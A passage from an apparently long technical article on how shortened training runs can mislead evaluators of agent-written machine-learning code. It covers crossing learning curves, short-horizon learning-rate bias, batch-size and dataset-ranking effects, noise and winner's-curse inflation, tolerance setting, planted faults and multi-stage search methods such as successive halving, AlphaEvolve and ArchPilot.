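| Karpathy's autoresearch, as Kahn reports it: changes found on a small model, then applied together to a larger one | Training time and model size | About 700 changes, 20 kept | Larger model trained 11% faster; no separate result for each change |
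| Magnusson and colleagues: small and large models trained on the same datasets | Model size and amount of text, to about 2% of the computing | 25 datasets, 300 pairs | About 80% of pairs in the right order |
| Viola: reanalysis of the same models | Model size and amount of text, by varying amounts | 13 smaller sizes, each choosing among 25 datasets | Chosen dataset within 1 point of the best for 4 of 13 sizes |
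| Huai and colleagues: agents tuned hyperparameters at both budgets | Training budget, to about 10% | 3 agents, 30 codebases | Same overall order of agents; different order on language tasks |

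## Why can a solution that wins the short run lose the full one?

A short run can rank two solutions in the wrong order because one learns faster while the other ends up better, or because the worse one got a lucky score. Repeating the short run reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for a difference in learning speed.

Suppose the losses (errors) of two solutions after *t* thousand training steps are

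A: 2.0 + 1.0/√*t*
B: 1.8 + 1.4/√*t*

| Training steps | Loss of A | Loss of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.20 | A |
| 2,000 | 2.71 | 2.79 | A |
| 4,000 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Tie |
| 16,000 | 2.25 | 2.15 | B |

The two *learning curves* cross at 4,000 steps, where the penalty from B's slow start, 0.4/√*t*, equals its eventual advantage of 0.2. If the full test has 16,000 steps, every shortened test with fewer than 4,000 favors the wrong solution, A, however often the evaluator repeats it. A's shrinking lead, from 0.20 at 1,000 steps to 0.08 at 2,000, is a warning that the ranking may change.

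Crossings are a particular problem for *successive halving*, a common search method that gives many candidates a short run, drops the worst, and repeats with longer runs for the rest. It would drop B in the first round. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for ordinary machine-learning methods, compares two groups of methods. Successive halving almost always picked the best method or the runner-up in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but its choices were significantly worse in the group whose curves often crossed.

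An evaluator could try to predict how each learning curve will continue. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) tests this on models that predict clicks. The predictions gave competitive results, but ordinary successive halving did better with the same amount of computing, because the prediction method first needs some complete curves to learn from.

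### Learning rates that favour quick progress

The learning rate is the best-understood reason a solution can win the short run and lose the full one. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that a learning rate chosen for its results after a few steps is usually far too small for a long run. This effect, called *short-horizon bias*, occurs only when gradients are noisy, as they normally are when each is estimated from a small batch of examples, and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

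A made-up model with two weights, *x* and *y*, illustrates this. Its loss is ½(*x*² + 0.01*y*²), and training starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 10, where both weights contribute equally to the loss. The loss is far more sensitive to *x*, but at every update noise shifts the apparent best value of *x* by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. One run uses a learning rate of 1 and the other uses 0.1. After 200 updates, both continue for another 20 at 0.1.

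| Learning rate for the first 200 updates | Average loss after 20 updates | After 200 | After 20 more at a rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The low rate leads after 20 updates and still leads after 200, because small steps average out the noise in *x*. By then the high rate has brought *y*, which converges slowly, almost to its optimum, but the noise hides this progress. Once the rate drops, the noise fades and the high-rate run's loss falls to about an eighth of the low-rate run's. Without noise, the high rate would also lead after 20 updates, with a loss of 0.33 against 0.49.

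Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a noisy problem with 1,000 dimensions. A schedule that chose the best learning rate and momentum one step at a time had a loss of 63.86 after 250 updates, while a schedule optimized for the whole run reached 4.25. When they removed the noise, the two schedules matched.

They also tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, aiming for the lowest loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps produced a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained.

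### Stopping before the learning rate falls

Most training programs lower the learning rate towards the end, and the noise fades during that stage. Stopping a long run partway leaves the stage out, so an evaluator who wants to include it can use a shorter run with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

With the popular cosine schedule, if the final rate is zero, the learning rate at step *t* of a run planned for *T* steps is

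½ × peak rate × [1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)].

A run stopped after 10% of its planned steps still has a learning rate at 98% of the peak, whereas a run planned for that length would have lowered it to zero. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes how this can reverse the ranking of two optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates). One may lead while the rate is high because it tolerates high rates, and the other may gain more when the rate falls.

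*No Train No Gain* (2023), a re-examination of methods for training language models faster, describes a mistake made in several of the papers it examined. The new method and the baseline are both set to train for the same number of steps, but the new method finishes sooner, and its developers compare the two models at that moment. The baseline's learning rate hasn't finished falling by then, so the baseline looks worse than it would at the end of its own schedule.

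The winner of a short run can lose the full-length one even when the short run is completed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, with ten others. The loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate fell. Even at the end of training, the best optimizer depended on how much text the model was trained on. Muon won with less text, but Soap and Kron overtook it at about 160 tokens per model parameter, eight times the usual recommendation.

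### Benefits that arrive late

Many training programs start with a *warmup*, during which the learning rate climbs to its peak. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained language models with warmups of different lengths, then kept the rate constant. At high peak rates, runs with longer warmups often performed worse early on but better by the end. The best runs of 128,000 updates had warmups of 30,000 to 50,000 updates, so an evaluator who stopped them at 20,000 would have seen only part of the warmup.

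They explain the late benefit with a simple model. In a direction where the loss has curvature *h*, an update with learning rate *η* multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *ηh*. If *ηh* is 1.9 at the peak rate, this factor is −0.9, so each update overshoots the minimum and leaves 90% of the error. During the warmup, *ηh* passes through values near 1, where one update removes almost all of the error. A longer warmup includes more of these updates, but it slows progress in flatter directions, which need a high rate for much progress.

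The trade-off has a regular form, so Topollai and Choromanska could predict it. They fitted a formula to the first 32,000 updates and used it to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 updates. On average, these warmups gave losses 0.0016 above those of the best warmups tested, compared with about 0.013 for the common rule of warming up for 10% of the run. Short runs can therefore predict some crossings, at least when an evaluator has several curves and knows what kind of trade-off to expect.

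An even later reversal occurs with *weight decay*, a form of regularization that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44% of training, then switched it off. At that point the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without weight decay. Its loss fell below the other model's only after 73% of training, and finished 0.0275 lower.

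| Share of training completed | Loss compared with no weight decay |
|---|---|
| 44%, when weight decay ends | 0.26 higher |
| 73% | Equal |
| 100% | 0.0275 lower |

The effect lasted because the weights stayed small. They were 12–16% of their size in the other run when the decay ended, and still only 60–66% at the end of training. Muon makes updates of roughly constant size, so each update changed the smaller weights by a larger proportion. In a model with 162 million parameters, Arefin and colleagues got a similar gain by copying only these proportional step sizes and holding weight size fixed. Most of that gain came from steps taken after the decay ended.

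They had found the schedule on the same 162-million-parameter model, trained to completion, and it worked on the larger model without further tuning. In this case, a complete run of a small model led to the right answer, while stopping the large model at half its planned length would have led to the wrong one.

Whether the benefit appears can also depend on how long the learning rate takes to fall. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with weight decay finished behind one without it when the rate fell during the last 10% of training, but ahead when the rate fell during the last 30%. As in the two-weight example, the paper's explanation is that the model with weight decay had made more progress early on, but noise hid that progress until the rate had been low for long enough.

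Regularization can also look better in a short run than in a full one. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), most runs with strong weight decay (0.5) beat those with the more usual 0.1 at every length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the bias just by favouring more regularization than the short run suggests.

### A batch size that was too small

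Karpathy's nanochat, a program for training small language models cheaply, provides an example. Its models are named for their depth, such as d12 and d26, and its main goal is to match GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations, in the least time. According to *Leaderboard*, nanochat's log of record runs, the original batch size of about 0.5 million tokens was tuned on d12, but d26 works better with about 1 million.

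In February 2026, doubling the batch to 1 million tokens helped cut d26's training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. The number of updates fell from 14,889 to 7,226, while the amount of text stayed nearly the same. This record run alone is weak evidence that the larger batch is better. Its CORE score rose by only 0.0024, well within the variation between identical runs, and its error on unseen text was slightly higher. But according to the log, separate experiments established that the larger batch works better for d26.

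This effect probably has more to do with the length of training than with model size, the explanation given in the log, since nanochat trains larger models on more text. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. A small batch allows more updates from the same text, which helps early on, when even a rough gradient points in a useful direction. Later, when the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise in the gradient, a larger batch becomes worthwhile.

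After the February experiments, nanochat began to calculate the batch size automatically. The formula in nanochat's *scaling laws* is

best batch size = 524,288 × (*D*/*D*₁₂)^0.383,

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *D*₁₂ is the number for d12. The best batch size doubles when the amount of text grows about sixfold. If the formula holds for shortened runs, an agent that tunes the batch size on 10% of the text will choose a value only about 41% as large as the full run needs (0.1 to the power 0.383).

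### Settings that suit one dataset better than another

Even when every candidate gets the same settings, those settings can decide the winner. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (December 2025) questions the common practice of training small trial models on different datasets with identical hyperparameters. A learning rate that suits one dataset may be too high for another, and the developers of the final, large model will normally tune its settings to the chosen data. The study therefore defines the best dataset as the one with the lowest loss once the settings have been tuned to it.

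In one experiment, GPT2-Small, a 125-million-parameter model, was trained on a web-text dataset called DCLM and on a version with more repetitive documents removed. DCLM gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Another experiment compared six mixtures of web text that an automatic filter had rated better or worse. A 70:30 mixture came first at a learning rate of 0.003, but after tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50:50 mixture's.

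A simplified calculation for a single update explains how such reversals arise. If *η* is the learning rate, the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) changes by about

−*ηa* + ½*η*²*b*,

where *a* measures how well the update's direction agrees with the direction that lowers the validation loss, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. In this invented example, dataset X has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 10, and dataset Y has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 7:

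| Learning rate | Change in loss with X | Change in loss with Y | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0077 | X |
| 0.15 | −0.0375 | −0.0413 | Y |
| Best rate for each | −0.0500 | −0.0457 | X |

At a small learning rate, the first term dominates and dataset X does better. At 0.15, the second term penalizes X more heavily and dataset Y does better, although X is better when each dataset is trained at its own best rate.

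The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically 0.00001 to 0.000001. The one-update calculation can't justify this by itself, because if *b* were 5 for dataset Y, Y would be better after tuning (−0.064), but X would still look better at the low rate. Experiments are the main support for the remedy, along with a theorem.

The theorem covers a simple two-layer network in which the first layer stays random and only the second learns. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as in an infinitely wide network, which stands for the best loss each dataset allows. The proof divides the result of training into a steady part, which reflects the quality of the data, and a random part, which comes from noisy updates. Lowering the learning rate makes the steady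 part dominate. Real language models train all their layers, so the theorem makes the remedy plausible but doesn't guarantee it works for them.

The experiments used 23 datasets, which differed in sources, quality filters and treatment of repeated text. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters and the large ones had 774 million to 1 billion. For each dataset, the researchers tuned the large model's learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

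The rank correlation between the small models' dataset rankings and the tuned 774-million-parameter model's was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates, but above 0.92 at low rates for all three families of small model. Choosing a dataset from the top of the ordinary-rate ranking could give a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset's, while the low-rate rankings consistently kept this gap small. The low-rate results also varied less between random seeds.

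In another experiment, the researchers saved a 70-million-parameter model at several points during its 11,000 training steps and compared the dataset ranking at each point with the final ranking from the tuned large model. With low learning rates, the rank correlation was above 0.95 after 3,000 steps, or 27% of the run. With ordinary learning rates, the ranking generally kept improving as training continued.

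After 1,000 steps, however, when the model was only halfway through its 2,000-step warmup, the ranking was notably worse at every learning rate. When the researchers cut the warmup to 200 steps, the ranking at 1,000 steps was about as good as later ones. They call this result preliminary, but it suggests that a short run's reliability depends on both its length and which part of the schedule it covers.

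These results apply to choosing data for language models trained on each text only once, with final models of up to 1 billion parameters. They don't show that a low learning rate helps to judge code. An agent's new optimizer or architecture may be valuable because it allows higher learning rates, and a low-rate test would hide that advantage. In a matching test, a low rate could let more faulty code fall within the tolerance, because the weights would barely move from their starting values and the results of faulty and correct code would be closer together.

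### How much of a winner's score is luck?

Even if no curves cross, an evaluator who tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best will usually overestimate how good it is, because scores vary even between identical runs. In March 2026, nanochat's developers ran the same training command seven times and reported CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. The average was 0.2571, just above GPT-2's 0.2565, but three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2.

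Suppose an agent produces 500 variants, all exactly as good as the original, with a true average score of 0.257. Each gets one run, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005. (This figure comes from nanochat's full-length runs; short runs could be more or less noisy.) The best of 500 such scores is on average about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.272. The best variant therefore appears to improve the score by 0.015, even though it is no better than the original.

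| Procedure | Total runs | Winner's average reported score | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per variant | 500 | 0.272 | 0.015 |
| Four runs per variant, averaged | 2,000 | 0.265 | 0.008 |
| One run per variant, then one fresh run of the winner | 501 | 0.257 | None on average |
| One run per variant, then ten fresh runs of the winner, averaged | 510 | 0.257 | None on average |

Averaging four runs per variant, each with a different seed, halves both the noise and the inflation but takes four times the compute. One fresh run of the winner removes the inflation, provided that the evaluator reports only the new score and doesn't average it with the original lucky one. That single score is still uncertain by about ±0.005, while an average of ten fresh runs is uncertain by ±0.0016.

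A fresh run corrects the winner's score but doesn't recover a better variant that the agent has discarded. Suppose one of the 500 variants really is better by 0.005. With one run each, it would come first only about 3% of the time, because so many ordinary variants could get lucky. Averaging four runs per variant would raise this to about 17%, and averaging sixteen would raise it to about 82%, but that would take 8,000 runs. A less noisy score would need fewer runs. For comparing runs on the same dataset, nanochat recommends the error on unseen text because it varies less than CORE.

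In most searches, the variants differ somewhat in quality. If their true scores also follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

(variance of the true scores) / (variance of the true scores + variance of the noise).

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.0025 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, then on average only 20% of a variant's measured lead over the mean is real. The best of 500 variants would appear to be 0.017 above the mean, but its true score would be only 0.0034 above it.

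The changes that an agent found on d12 in Karpathy's autoresearch have, together, passed a check of this kind. nanochat reports that five fresh runs of the larger d24 with these changes averaged a CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for the seven earlier runs, even though the new runs used about 8% less text. If the noise was the same in both sets, the difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. These were full-length runs of the larger model, so they also tested whether the gains lasted beyond the short runs, which more d12 runs of the same length could not have shown.

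## How should an evaluator build and check a shortened test?

Before relying on a shortened test, an evaluator can put a sample of attempts through both the short and the full version and compare the verdicts. The AutoExperiment comparison did this for one agent at one level of difficulty. A more thorough check has six steps:

1. Decide whether the test is for matching or ranking. A matching test needs a reference solution and a tolerance, while a ranking test needs a baseline and a measure of how much a wrong choice costs.
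2. Run the reference solution several times at both lengths, with different seeds. The spread of the results shows how far apart two correct runs can be.
3. Collect attempts from several agents, on easy and hard tasks. Error rates measured on one agent's mistakes may not hold for another's.
4. Add solutions with deliberate faults. They can reveal blind spots that a sample of agents' attempts happens to miss.
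5. Put every attempt through both tests and publish the two-by-two table for each task. A pooled figure can hide one task on which the short test works badly.
6. Repeat the comparison when the agents or the tasks change, because the mix of mistakes changes with them.

### Setting the tolerance

Suppose the evaluator runs the reference solution *n* times and the results follow a bell curve with a measured standard deviation of *s*. The range that will contain the next correct result 95% of the time is

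average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. It is larger when *n* is small, because a few runs give only a rough idea of the true spread.

A 95% range is too narrow when an attempt has to match several results. With AutoExperiment's average of 6.08 results for one missing function, and independent results, a correct attempt would pass only 73% of the time. To give the whole attempt a 95% chance, each result needs a 99.2% range. The table shows how far both ranges extend on either side of the average:

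| Runs of the reference solution | 95% range | 99.2% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 standard deviations | 12.5 standard deviations |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

With only three runs of the shortened test, the tolerance has to be so wide that many faulty solutions would fall within it. Ten runs make it less than a third as wide, and take two hours if each run takes 12 minutes. The full test needs its own tolerance, which the evaluator may have to set from only three to five runs.

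The measured spread will differ between experiments, so the 5% tolerance that Kim and colleagues apply to every result in AutoExperiment may be too strict for noisy experiments and too loose for stable ones.

A fixed seed allows a much tighter tolerance, since the tolerance only has to cover rounding differences between repeated runs. Even if those runs agree exactly, it should still cover the rounding of the reported number, or the evaluator will repeat CORE-Bench's mistake. But a fixed seed causes correct code to fail when it draws its random numbers in a different order. To avoid this, the evaluator can test with the fixed seed first, then rerun any failed attempt with several seeds and compare its average with the reference solution's.

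In a ranking test, comparing each solution with the baseline can remove much of the noise. Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training*, studied models that predict clicks on advertisements and train on the data in time order. Each model's loss varied far more from day to day than the models differed from one another. But the losses of all the models rose and fell together, so subtracting the loss of one reference model removed most of the variation. Likewise, an evaluator can train the baseline on the same shortened data, in the same order, and subtract its result from each solution's before comparing them.

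Isik and colleagues also suggest that a ranking is good enough if the loss from choosing the wrong model is no larger than the variation caused by randomness in training. A stricter standard would make little sense, because a single full run couldn't reliably distinguish models that close either.

### Agents' attempts and planted faults

Evaluators who have saved earlier attempts can run the full test on a random sample from each agent and difficulty level instead of generating new attempts. When few attempts pass the short test, it is more efficient to run the full test on all the passes and only a sample of the failures. Suppose 9 of 94 attempts pass, and the evaluator fully tests those 9 and 17 of the 85 failures. Each of the 17 represents five failures, so the evaluator has to multiply the counts from this sample by five before calculating recall or the false-pass rate. Precision needs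 no correction because it depends only on attempts that passed the short test.

The simplest planted fault is a solution that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from airline customers. Some requests can't be fulfilled, such as a request to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and an empty response to these counted as a success. An agent that always returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o.

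The same study found that KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for GPUs, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs covered too few cases. For example, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a test that uses only negative inputs can't distinguish it from a function that always returns zero. A shortened experiment has the same weakness when its score is zero whatever the code does.

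Kim and colleagues did carry out a basic check of this kind. They selected functions whose removal made the program crash, which shows that the program needs each function. It doesn't show that a slightly wrong version would change the reported numbers. For that, the evaluator has to plant subtler faults, and each one that slips through suggests a repair. The faults and repairs in this table are inferred from how training programs work:

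| Planted fault | Likely reason if it passes the short test | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The loss function returns a constant | The score is zero with or without training | Compare a more sensitive score |
| One layer is cut off from training | The run has too few updates for the layer to matter | Train for more updates |
| The learning rate falls at epoch 300 instead of 30 | The run ends before epoch 30 | Call the function that sets the rate separately, with late epoch numbers |
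| A small last batch counts as much as a full one | All the evaluation data fit in one batch | Evaluate on enough data for a full batch and a partial one |
| The code mishandles a rare class | The sample contains no example of the class | Choose the sample so that every class appears |

The evaluator can test each repair by running the same faulty solution again.

The evaluator also has to run planted faults through the full test, because some changes that look harmful aren't. For example, multiplying the loss by ten makes every update ten times as large in plain gradient descent, but it changes almost nothing with Adam, a common optimizer, because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If a solution with a planted fault passes both tests, its pass on the short test isn't an error.

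The evaluator should report results for planted faults in a separate table from results for agents' attempts. The evaluator decides how many obvious and subtle faults to plant, so a false-pass rate that included them would partly reflect that choice. Results for planted faults alone can be misleading, as with Gwardys's quick checks, which did far better on inserted errors than on real bugs.

### How many attempts are enough?

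Suppose an evaluator finds no false passes among *n* attempts that fail the full test. If the true false-pass rate is *f* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *f* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small rates, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that the false-pass rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 failing attempts without a single false pass. If some false passes do turn up, the number rises:

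| False passes found | Upper bound on the false-pass rate | Failing attempts needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | about 775 |

Only attempts that fail the full test count towards *n*. If 55% of attempts pass it, the evaluator needs about 670 attempts to get 300 failures, but if only 10% pass, about 330 are enough. Recall depends on the attempts that pass the full test, so it is harder to measure when few do. To bound the share of correct attempts that the short test rejects to 1%, the evaluator needs 300 correct attempts, none of them rejected. If 10% of attempts pass the full test, that takes about 3,000 attempts.

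Even a false-pass rate of 1% is too high for very hard tasks, because precision falls as correct attempts become rarer. If only 2% of attempts were correct and recall were 92%, about 35% of the passes would be false. The evaluator would need to bound the false-pass rate well below 1% or find another way to catch false passes.

Attempts from the same codebase are not independent, so a large sample can be much less informative than it looks. Suppose 300 failing attempts come from four codebases, 75 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts from the same codebase. They provide only as much information as about 36 independent attempts, by the survey formula for clustered samples, and the bound is 8.4% instead of 1%. If the 300 attempts came from 30 codebases, they would be equivalent to about 158 independent attempts, and the bound would be 1.9%. Adding codebases therefore helps much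 more than adding attempts from the same ones.

### Fully testing only some of the attempts

If a full test takes 10 hours, testing 300 failing attempts takes 3,000 hours. An evaluator who can't spend that many hours can use the short test to choose which attempts to test in full.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 attempts to test. The full test takes 10 hours and the shortened test takes 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. (For comparison, GPT-4o's average session on an AutoExperiment task took just over 11 minutes, including the experiments.) Ten attempts pass the shortened test and 90 fail.

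| Procedure | Hours | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Full test for all 100 | 1,000 | None, since the full test is the standard |
| Short test for all 100 | 20 | False passes and false failures |
| Short test for all 100, then full test for the 10 passes | 120 | False failures |
| The same, plus full test for 10 random failures | 220 | False failures, but with an estimate of their number |

The third procedure uses 12% of the resources needed to test everything in full. It removes every false pass, however high the short test's false-pass rate is, because no attempt counts as correct until it has passed the full test. But the reported pass rate will be too low if any correct attempts fail the short test.

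The random sample of failures corrects for this. Suppose 8 of the 10 attempts that passed the shortened test also pass the full one, and 1 of the 10 sampled failures turns out to be correct. Each sampled failure represents nine failures, so the estimated number of correct attempts is 8 + 9 = 17, rather than 8.

Ten failures are too few to estimate precisely how many of the 90 are false failures. If one of the ten is a correct attempt, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 36. Even if none is, there could still be as many as 22. A sample this size can therefore reveal that a short test rejects a large share of good solutions, but it can't show that false failures are rare.

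The evaluator can make better use of the same 100 hours by choosing which attempts to test based on how they failed. Suppose 50 of the 90 crashed, 30 gave results far from the reference solution's, and 10 were just outside the tolerance. The 10 near misses are the most likely to be correct, while code that crashes in the short run will usually crash in the full one too. Testing six of the near misses and four of the 30 would probably find more false failures than testing ten chosen at random. Each near miss tested would then represent 10/6 attempts, and each of the other four would represent 30/4. The evaluator should also look at a few crashes, in case the changes that shortened the experiment caused them.

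The procedure saves less time when more of the agent's attempts pass the short test. Not counting the sample of failures, it takes 520 hours if 50 attempts pass and 920 if 90 pass. With a very strong agent, the short test filters out so few attempts that running the full test on all of them takes hardly any longer.

Two-stage testing also keeps the validation up to date. Each full test adds a result to the two-by-two table, so if a new agent makes subtler mistakes, the evaluator will see a larger share of its passes fail the full test. A single comparison done before the benchmark's release can't detect such a change.

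### Searches that use several stages

Ranking tests have used more than two stages for years. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied successive halving to the choice of hyperparameters. The method already existed for a related statistical problem. It divides the budget equally among the rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one. With 16 candidates and 64 hours, the search looks like this:

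| Round | Candidates | Additional hours for each | Total hours in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The winner has trained for 15 hours by the end, and giving all 16 candidates that long would take 240 hours. In their experiments, Jamieson and Talwalkar typically reached similar accuracy to the baseline methods about ten times faster.

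Early results can never rule out a candidate with certainty. Every learning curve eventually levels off, but the evaluator doesn't know how soon, and a candidate that looks bad now may still have most of its improvement ahead of it. The order of two candidates is guaranteed to be final only once each one's loss will stay close enough to its final value, where "close enough" means within half the gap between the two final losses. In the previous section's example, that gap is 0.2, and the better solution takes the lead for good at 4,000 steps. The slower curve comes within 0.1 of its final value only after 196,000 steps. Waiting for the guarantee is therefore much too cautious as a stopping rule, and in practice evaluators accept some risk.

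That risk depends largely on the length of the first round. A longer first round is less likely to eliminate candidates that improve late, but it leaves room for fewer candidates. Hyperband, a later method that Isik and colleagues describe, avoids having to choose one length by running successive halving several times with first rounds of different lengths.

A rule made for one task can do better than these general schedules. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) studied a method that evolves neural networks, here to recognize handwritten digits. Runs that hadn't begun to learn by the third generation never did, so the researchers could stop them early. This saved 41.6% of the computing, and the rule's F-score was 0.872. The rule used 64% less computing than Hyperband and gave better results on average, though Hyperband's best network was slightly better. But the researchers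 calibrated the rule on random starting networks and warn that it doesn't suit the later refinement of good ones. An agent's attempts can change in the same way during a search, from rough first drafts to small edits of a program that already works.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Google DeepMind that improves programs by repeatedly editing them and keeping the promising versions. The agent can test each version in stages. It first runs the program at a small scale to filter out faulty ones, then gives the rest increasingly difficult tests. A program moves on to the next test only if it did well on all the earlier ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, rather than the millions needed by its predecessor, FunSearch, so it can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single program. FunSearch was limited to evaluations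 of up to 20 minutes on one processor.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends checking a program in two stages before measuring its performance. The first stage looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main code. A program that fails gets a huge penalty, such as minus one trillion, and skips the resource-intensive tests. The second stage runs functional tests and scores the program by the share it passes, so that AlphaEvolve can distinguish nearly correct programs from badly wrong ones. Only correct programs go on to the third stage, which measures performance. An evaluator of research code could put a matching test in the second stage and a ranking test in the third, for example when an agent tries to make a training program faster without changing its results.

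Extra stages save compute but can add false failures. If each of three stages keeps 95% of the good solutions, and the losses are independent, only 86% survive all three. Checking a random sample of the solutions rejected at each stage would show where the losses occur.

### ArchPilot

*ArchPilot* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the short test during the search. It is a system of three language-model agents that writes and improves machine-learning programs. It trains each new program for one epoch on 10% of the training data, then measures performance on ordinary validation data, on data with added noise, and on data with some input features hidden. The system uses a weighted average of these three scores to guide the search, and trains promising programs in full.

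Once at least five programs have full results, ArchPilot recalculates the weights so that the average predicts those results as well as possible. If the weights change noticeably, it rescores all earlier programs and restarts the search from the best ones. It stops using short runs when the budget is nearly used up, when less than two hours remain, or when so many programs have bugs that the short runs seem a poor guide to the task.

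Yuan and colleagues tested the system on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They compared it with AIDE and ML-Master, two earlier agents that rely on full training runs. Each agent used GPT-4.1 and had 2.5 GPU-hours per competition. In the last column, which gives the average relative position on the competition leaderboards, lower is better:

| Agent | Valid submissions | Above the median competitor | Gold medals | Average position |
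|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 59 of 75 | 18 | 8 | 0.695 |
| ML-Master | 65 | 20 | 8 | 0.654 |
| ArchPilot | 67 | 22 | 9 | 0.615 |

ArchPilot came first, but by only one or two competitions in the counts. Its largest lead over ML-Master in average position was on the hardest competitions, at about 0.65 against 0.73, which fits the idea that short runs help most when full training takes a lot of compute. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the short runs, because the three systems differ in many other ways and Yuan and colleagues don't report how well the short-run scores predicted the full results.

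Recalculating the weights is a sensible way to use full results, but ArchPilot gets those results mainly from programs that already scored well in the short runs. If the short runs undervalue a whole class of programs, such as large models that learn slowly, few of them will get full training and the system will have little evidence of the error. Fully training an occasional randomly chosen program would reduce this problem, just as a random sample of failures does in two-stage testing. Five full results are also very few for setting three weights, although the fitting method limits extreme weights.

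### Fitting a trend to several short runs

An evaluator can also train each solution at several short lengths and extend the trend. Take the same pair of crossing curves as before. Solution A leads at 1,000 and 2,000 steps, but B is improving faster. A *power law*, in which each doubling of the training length multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, gives these forecasts when fitted to those two points:

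| Solution | Loss at 1,000 steps | Loss at 2,000 steps | Forecast for 16,000 | Actual loss at 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.71 | 1.99 | 2.25 |
| B | 3.20 | 2.79 | 1.85 | 2.15 |

Both forecasts are too low because a power law keeps falling after the real curves level off. But they correctly predict that B will win, which neither short run shows on its own. Real runs are noisy, unlike this example, so the evaluator would need more points to be sure that B's faster progress wasn't luck.

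Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, tested this approach on more than 40 changes to models that recommend products or films. They assumed that

loss = *a* × *N*ᵇ × *D*ᶜ,

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers to be estimated separately for each change. Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary linear regression, which also gives a range of uncertainty for the forecast. They trained at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, and accepted a change if it had more than a 90% chance of lowering the full-scale loss by at least 1%.

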